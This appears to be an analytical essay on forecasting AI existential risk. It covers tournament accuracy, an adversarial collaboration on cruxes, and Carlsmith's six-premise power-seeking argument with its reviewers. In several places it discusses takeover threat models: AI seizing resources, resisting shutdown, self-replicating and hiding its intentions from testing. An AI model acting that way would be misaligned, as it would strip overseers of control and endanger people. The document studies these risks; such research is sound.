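By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

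| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On a yes/no question, giving 9.7% to something that then happens results in a Brier score of 1.63 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and giving it 24.6% results in 1.14. Both groups had spent months in a tournament with many questions about AI, yet on these four results they did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.5. The four results aren't independent, however, because they all depended on how quickly language models would improve, so one shared mistake could account for all four poor forecasts.

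Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were closer to the truth only in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may have understood AI better than the superforecasters did. But the AI experts and the climate experts, who were different people, may also both have overrated how quickly their own field would advance, which made forecasts more accurate in AI only because AI advanced quickly.

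Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Effort may account for some of that gap, but the participants also had more knowledge or more forecasting skill to begin with.

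Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules take minutes to apply, yet after dozens of hours of deliberation the typical individual was no more accurate than they were on these questions. The institute points out that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The rules would be of little use for forecasting AI takeover, because the no-change rule would give it a probability of zero every year until it happened, and there is no trend in takeovers to extend.

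Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who outperforms 84% of the others. That is a large gain for a method that requires no extra thought from anyone. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. For AI extinction, though, the median forecast depends mainly on whom the organisers ask.

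These results can't show whether debating a question made forecasts of it more accurate. That would require comparing each person's first and last forecasts on the questions that have resolved. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament had collected too few early forecasts on the short-range questions to measure how opinions had changed. He called this a flaw, explaining that the organisers had spread people over too many questions and that he would now ask fewer.

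### Short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk

The organisers had hoped that short-range results would help show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far they haven't. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Skill may still be relevant to forecasting AI extinction. The worried and unworried participants gave similar answers to the short-range questions, so their scores would have been similar whatever happened. The questions also covered many subjects besides AI, and nearly all the participants were fairly good forecasters, which makes any correlation harder to find.

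The experts' better record at forecasting AI benchmarks also doesn't do much to support their estimate of extinction risk, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon win mathematics medals and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. Karger found that even among the experts, those who expected faster growth in AI spending and computing didn't differ much from the others on risk.

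Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A commenter on the institute's summary of its AI posts contrasted this with the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. The questions differ, since a takeover might not kill the 10% of humanity that counts as a catastrophe, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

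AI has progressed faster than the tournament's participants expected, but experts' estimates of the risk have not clearly risen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites newer expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050, compared with 0.35% and 5% from the tournament's AI experts. The newer estimates come from a different panel and may be based on a different definition of catastrophe, so they don't show that experts became less worried.

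The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he hasn't, superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that experts did, which would be very little evidence that their forecast was better.

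## Eight weeks of debate between AI-risk sceptics and the concerned

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that the two sides still disagreed because they had never engaged properly. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough for even a smart person to absorb the case that AI could cause human extinction. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a smaller project on AI risk alone. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

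The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

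The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved by about a fifth of its starting value, although the sceptics had worked more than twice as long. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

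Even these small changes may have had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they were reacting to how seriously governments and the public had started to take AI after the release of GPT-4. One of the three cut their forecast from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. Only one of the six clearly credited the project's discussions, which had made an AI takeover without immediate extinction seem more likely. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

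### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that participants hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other's arguments. To test this, the organisers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's account of its own case with the other group's summary of it.

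The two groups' summaries of the arguments matched well. Both groups described the sceptics as arguing that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Both described the concerned group as arguing that AI is progressing fast, that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human goals, and that competition will make developers careless.

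Still, the organisers judged the match themselves, and it wasn't perfect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's point that survival would also require many things to go right. This may be the most important point they could have omitted, because it reverses their own main argument. But it is hard to believe that a better summary would have closed a gap this large, and the simple version of Alexander's explanation, that people needed more time with the arguments, now looks unlikely.

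### How to value a crux

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to name cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their views about 2100. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then forecast 33 of the most promising questions, spending about ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four more, some of which were reworked versions of the first 33. All but one of the questions resolve by 2030.

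For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of existential catastrophe if so. The researchers calculated the forecast for a "no" from these. A question is a good crux if both answers have a reasonable chance of being true and learning the answer would substantially change the forecast.

Suppose the person who gives AI takeover an 8% chance thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers and resist shutdown by 2030. If that happens, their forecast will rise to 20%, and if it doesn't, their forecast will fall to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. The forecast will move by 12 points with probability 0.2 and by 3 points with probability 0.8, so the expected size of the change is 4.8 points.

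Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this idea, which they call the value of information. If C is the crux and U the distant event, it is:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

P(U|C) is the forecast of U if the crux happens. D measures how far a new forecast q is from an old forecast p:

D[q, p] = q log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, the value of information is about 0.0086. Learning for certain whether takeover would happen would be worth 0.121 to the same person, so the crux provides about 7% of the maximum. The researchers report this percentage because someone who starts at 0.1% is already nearly certain and can't expect to learn much in absolute terms.

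A consistent forecaster can expect to change their mind, but not in a known direction. During a call, one sceptic guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, then realised that this meant the present forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

### What the cruxes were worth

The table shows the median answers for five of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they aren't always consistent with each other.

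| Question, by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Concerned group's risk forecast, if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk forecast, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
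| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably expected people they trusted to have good reasons for doing so, and weren't planning just to copy them. The median sceptic would not be swayed if AI safety researchers changed their minds. Several popular topics were completely uninformative for the median person in either group, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth and whether the government would require safety tests.

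The researchers also calculated each crux's value of discrimination, which measures how much two people's disagreement should shrink once the crux resolves. They did this for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question was the first in the table, about evaluations by METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some version of it was the most useful crux for 49 of the pairs.

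For this question, the middle pair were a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, which is a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. The sceptic gave a 15% chance of a yes and the concerned participant 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. On their measure, this crux was expected to remove 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. (Averaging the two gaps directly gives a slightly smaller reduction, about 1.0 point, because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

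Even this small gain depends on the sceptic being partly right about the near future. With the concerned participant's own 31.5% chance of a yes, their two possible forecasts average 22.9%, which is where they started, so the expected gap doesn't shrink. It shrinks only because the combined probability of a yes is lower than 31.5%. The two would mostly converge over years in which nothing alarming happened and the concerned participant gradually lowered their forecast.

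Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that short-term expectations explain little of the disagreement. The answer to any one question would have changed forecasts little, but the researchers never asked how people would respond to several answers at once, and five surprising answers together might change a forecast a lot. A very good single crux was also unlikely to exist, because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%.

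The conditional forecasts may not be reliable either. The organisers asked twice about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Forecasters spent ten minutes on the first version of the question and an hour on the later one. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour, which was lower than the group's forecast without the disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The extra 50 minutes of thought therefore changed the disasters' effect on the median forecast from an increase in risk to a decrease, although nobody can say which forecast was better.

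People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered those forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less when the questions covered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. Sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The organisers also asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

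| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining what happens. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems. They gave that last outcome a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

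Part of the dispute is therefore about timing, but the similar totals make the groups look closer than they are, because they combine extinction with outcomes that humanity could survive. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. Forecasts for 3023 must also be even harder to trust than forecasts for 2100. The sceptics' 20% for the final eight centuries may mainly reflect how much can happen in that time.

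### Long arguments and base rates

The last explanation was that the groups disagree about how to reason about the future in general. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent than itself.

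The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. One such argument is that, because of instrumental convergence, a sufficiently capable AI system would push humanity aside to secure resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics could follow the argument but wanted to see AI systems actually behave this way. One sceptic, given the alias Blake, said that theories usually fail when tested against reality.

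A commenter on the institute's summary defended this view, saying that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This one had failed to persuade clever people chosen for their forecasting records, which the commenter took as a strong sign that it wasn't good enough. The commenter also thought believers had more reason to be biased, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

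The concerned group replied that base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, aren't much help when nothing similar has happened. Advanced AI could be compared with earlier technologies, none of which caused extinction, or with the arrival of a more intelligent species, which often did. One concerned participant argued that when the possible comparisons suggest such different levels of risk, nobody should start out extremely confident. Another commenter suggested that the concerned need long arguments because they have to explain why the future will break with the past, while sceptics can simply cite the record.

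That explains why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make them more reliable. The objection based on the number of steps, though, applies to both sides. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for it to survive. Either calculation can produce a small number, so the estimated risk depends largely on whether survival or extinction is treated as the default.

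I think the case against long arguments is a good reason to doubt a forecast of 20%, but only weak support for the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Suppose a sceptic gives the concerned group's reasoning a 1 in 20 chance of being sound, and accepts a risk of 20% if it is. That alone adds 1 percentage point to the forecast, about eight times the sceptics' median. To stay at 0.12%, the sceptic would need to put the chance that the reasoning is sound below 1 in 160. Few people have a record of judging arguments that would justify so much confidence, and superforecasters earned their records on questions where base rates were available.

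It is also unclear whether this is a general difference in outlook. Another commenter pointed out that the concerned participants might trust long arguments on many subjects, or only those for an idea they are attached to. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to find out whether the same people divide the same way in other debates.

Single probabilities may also hide part of the disagreement. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one known side and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. Sceptics who count only demonstrated dangers may be estimating the minimum risk, while concerned participants who count everything they can't rule out estimate the maximum.

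### What the lack of agreement shows

The debate could have improved some forecasts even though it didn't produce agreement. The concerned group's median moved from 25% to 20%, which will have improved its Brier score from 0.125 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 2, if there is no existential catastrophe by 2100, and worsened it from 1.125 to 1.28 if there is one.

But 0.12% and 20% can't both be close to the right forecast given all the evidence the two groups shared. At least one group, and possibly both, remained badly wrong after weeks of careful work. Anyone who hopes that a hundred hours of study and debate will reliably produce a good estimate of AI risk has to explain why that didn't happen here.

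*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's proof that rational people who start with the same beliefs must agree once their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. It also notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful. The participants in this debate clearly began with different beliefs, and neither group fully trusted the other's reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show that their continued disagreement was irrational.

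Their stubbornness isn't unusual either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could often run a study together and look at the result, whereas the AI participants could mostly only exchange arguments and agree to look again in 2030.

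The project was also small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly. People with less settled views might have changed them more. Like the 2022 tournament, the project had no comparison group that followed the news without debating.

### Cruxes that have moved since 2023

One of the 2030 questions has effectively been answered. It asked participants whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI in November 2026. The question requires a panel of experts to confirm that AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

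The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Neither group had expected the answer to change its forecast of existential catastrophe much. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was lower if AI succeeded, at 20% compared with about 24%.

Most of the other questions are about whether something will happen by 2030, so they can resolve early only if the answer is yes. One of these is the question about METR's evaluations, which resolves yes only if evaluators find all three abilities in the same generation of models. Much of the agreement expected from that question would come from a no, which nobody can record until the end of 2030. The question about superforecasters' opinions requires a new survey that year.

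The institute doesn't appear to have published a second round of forecasts from the 22 participants. Asking them again now would be worthwhile, because they stated in 2023 what they would believe if AI solved one of these problems. Comparing those statements with their new forecasts would help show whether people can predict how they will respond to evidence, which the method of valuing cruxes depends on.

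## Joseph Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate of AI takeover and its reviewers

The sceptics in the 2023 debate distrusted long theoretical arguments about AI. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had already written out one such argument and put a probability on each step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he finished in April 2021 with input from 22 people, he estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems would seize power and ruin humanity's prospects by 2070.

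### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which he abbreviates as APS. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to pursue objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

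Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last two columns show what the final estimate would be if only that probability changed by ten percentage points.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Final answer if ten points higher | Final answer if ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
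| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (at 100%) | 4.6% |

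Multiplying the six probabilities gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

No single ten-point change matters much, but if all six probabilities rise by ten points (the last only to 100%), the product is 12.7%, and if all six fall by ten points, it is 1.6%. Few people could say whether the chance of something so unfamiliar is 40% or 50%, so two readers who broadly agree with Carlsmith could reach estimates that differ by almost a factor of eight. His own low-end and high-end numbers for the premises gave an even wider range, from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

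Carlsmith put most of his work into the middle four of the six steps. He took the 65% for the first step from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't defend, and he said he hadn't thought very much about the last step.

His reasoning about the third premise is an example of that work. Developers select AI systems for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, so Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might do much to achieve that. Ordinary testing should also expose many bad systems before deployment, unless the systems hide their intentions. After weighing these arguments, he gave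 the premise a probability of 40%.

For the fourth premise, he expected smaller failures to give some warning but doubted that countries would coordinate well enough to act on it. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of disempowering everyone.

He also had two doubts about the exercise. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. And most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He tried to adjust his numbers for both, but admitted he could do so only hazily.

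In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no reasons and no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed. Modest changes could account for the increase, since raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh of its value, or 6 to 11 percentage points, brings the product to 10%. He later wrote an essay about whether people should anticipate such revisions.

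### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the report, and published twelve of the reviews with the reviewers' own probabilities. The overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was just under 3%, but it depends on whom Open Philanthropy invited. Some of the reviewers, including Soares, had commented on earlier stages of the report.

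The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of two reviewers who disagreed strongly: Ben Garfinkel, who had published criticisms of the classic arguments for AI risk, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project. It also gives the median answers of the superforecasters who forecast the same premises afterwards.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters, alone | Superforecasters, final |
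|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 30% | 77% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 15% | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 95% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 0.3% | 1% |

Garfinkel's six probabilities multiply to 0.4% and Kokotajlo's to 44%, about a hundred times higher. They differ by a factor of five on the third premise, three on the fifth, and about two and a half on the first. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult, and thought full disempowerment was very likely to follow a failure on the scale of $1 trillion. They nearly agree on the incentives, so a debate between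 them could start with these two disagreements instead.

The estimates for each premise can also show that two reviewers with the same overall estimate should respond very differently to the same news. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but Wallace gave the first premise 10% and the fourth 95%, while the engineer gave the first 90% and the fourth 10%. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's numbers would imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's about 2.5%.

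### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy then gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have its superforecasters review the report and forecast its premises. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with AI expertise, answered separately in September 2022. Good Judgment later put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and work as a team, and it reopened the questions for a last round of updates in May 2023.

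The group's overall median rose from 0.3% to 1%. This increase is hard to attribute to the discussion, because other superforecasters joined at the second stage and there were eight months of AI news between the stages. The medians for the first three premises rose and those for the last three fell, so the superforecasters became more confident both that dangerous AI systems would be tempting to build and that people would keep them under control.

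By the end, the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about the later premises. Their final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, their medians multiply to 0.5%, about one-fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%.

Part of this second gap comes from the sixth premise, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. But changing the superforecasters' 40% to his 95% would only raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. The fourth and fifth premises, which are about what AI systems and people will do, matter much more.

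Some of the superforecasters' other answers are hard to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. The definitions differ, so both could be right, although Carlsmith doubts that the difference justifies so large a gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of artificial general intelligence, if it arrives by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice their estimate for 2070, perhaps because the later deadline leaves another 130 years for a catastrophe to occur.

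Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly after seeing the results. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. He conceded that good forecasters' skill may lie in how they weigh considerations, which their written arguments might not show. If so, he could be wrong to ignore the reviewers' estimates even if he found every review unconvincing.

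He also cited the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as evidence that superforecasters give lower estimates even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A participant replied that most of the superforecasters hadn't engaged in any depth, and that the participant's own group had hardly argued at all.

Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters after discussing the same report section by section over several weekly meetings. Eli Lifland, a founder of the group and one of the twelve reviewers, recalled that almost all the members seemed to put disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. The superforecasters' final medians imply about 0.5% for the same event. Samotsvety had more members from the effective altruism movement, which may explain part of the difference. The group later estimated a 25%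 chance of takeover by 2100. That estimate falls to 14% if it includes only the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in the movement before joining, which is still far above the superforecasters' figure, although it covers a longer period.

### How many steps can make a forecast too low

Several reviewers thought that Carlsmith's method was biased towards low answers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to destroy humanity, calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

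By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's numbers for the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance. That gap is better evidence of a mistake than Trump's eventual victory, which wouldn't prove Silver wrong by itself. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances of passing the fifth should be higher.

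The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and two steps towards disaster each have a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each step then has a 50% chance overall. But if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. The chance of both is therefore 41%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying 50% by 50%.

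Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this, since each assumes that the earlier premises are true. He acknowledged that people find it hard to imagine having learned that those premises are true and may adjust too little. They may also hesitate to give extreme probabilities. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the chance of all six happening is 74%, but a forecaster who says 80% for each gets only 26%.

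Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might deploy a power-seeking system by accident, even if it didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith therefore regarded 5% as a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

To check whether the number of steps had affected his answer, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe. These checks are weak, as he admitted, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises. The restated versions subtract each probability from 100%, so they had to match the originals. They don't address Soares's view, shared by the concerned group, that survival requires many things to go right.

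The superforecasters offer a slightly better test, because Good Judgment asked them for an overall estimate as well as the six probabilities, and whether the two differed. At least two of the 21 gave overall estimates much higher than the product of their six probabilities. One gave probabilities that multiply to about 0.007% but put the overall risk at 5%, roughly 700 times higher. Another's multiply to 0.4%, compared with an overall estimate of 15%. Both may have been counting catastrophes that don't require all six premises, or may have misread a question. A third superforecaster's overall estimate was lower than the product, at 12% compared with 16%.

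The medians, which may again come from different people, are inconclusive. When the superforecasters worked alone, the product of their medians for the steps was 0.9%, three times their median overall estimate. After the discussion, the product was 0.2%, a fifth of their new median overall estimate.

Dividing a forecast into steps can still be reasonable despite these errors. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. He had warned that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list extra stages. Kaufman defended his estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying that he had wanted cryonics to work and that, before doing the calculation, he had decided how high the probability would need to be. He thinks listing the steps helps people who have little else to go on, because it makes them consider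 what could go wrong.

Carlsmith made a related point in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Takeover still requires several things to happen when a forecaster gives it a single number, but the forecaster can more easily forget some of them. Researchers can test whether dividing a question into steps improves accuracy on questions that resolve soon, as they have begun to do with AI forecasters.

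### How detail can make a forecast too high

Elaborating a forecast can also raise it. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so the same event can seem more likely when described in more detail. In one of their experiments, students estimated the percentage of deaths due to various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but those for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

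One possible explanation was that people took the mention of heart disease as a hint that it was common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler let the final digit of each person's phone number stand for a number of children, and had the person guess what share of couples have a family of that size. Nobody could take a random digit as a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

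In the theory, s(A) is the support for a description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and s(B) is the support for the alternative. The judged probability of A is:

P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If AI takeover has a support of 1 and no takeover has a support of 9, the judged probability of takeover is 10%. Suppose someone then describes three detailed routes to takeover, and their combined support is 2. The probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the world. If someone instead describes several ways humanity might stay in control, and this doubles the support for no takeover to 18, the probability of takeover falls to 1/19, or about 5%. A hundred hours of reading could therefore move a forecast up or down depending mostly on which outcome the reading describes in more detail.

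Tetlock found the same effect among political experts. In scenario exercises described in his 2005 book on expert judgement, he asked them about the possible futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Only one of the outcomes could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts had worked through detailed scenarios for each, the total exceeded one. Experts who drew on many small ideas, usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than those with one big idea. They could imagine more ways for each outcome to happen, and found too many of them plausible.

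*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies a similar warning to arguments that list many routes to the same outcome. If there are ten mutually exclusive routes to takeover, each with a true chance of 1%, the total is 10%. A forecaster who assigns each route 3% because that sounds suitably small will arrive at 30%.

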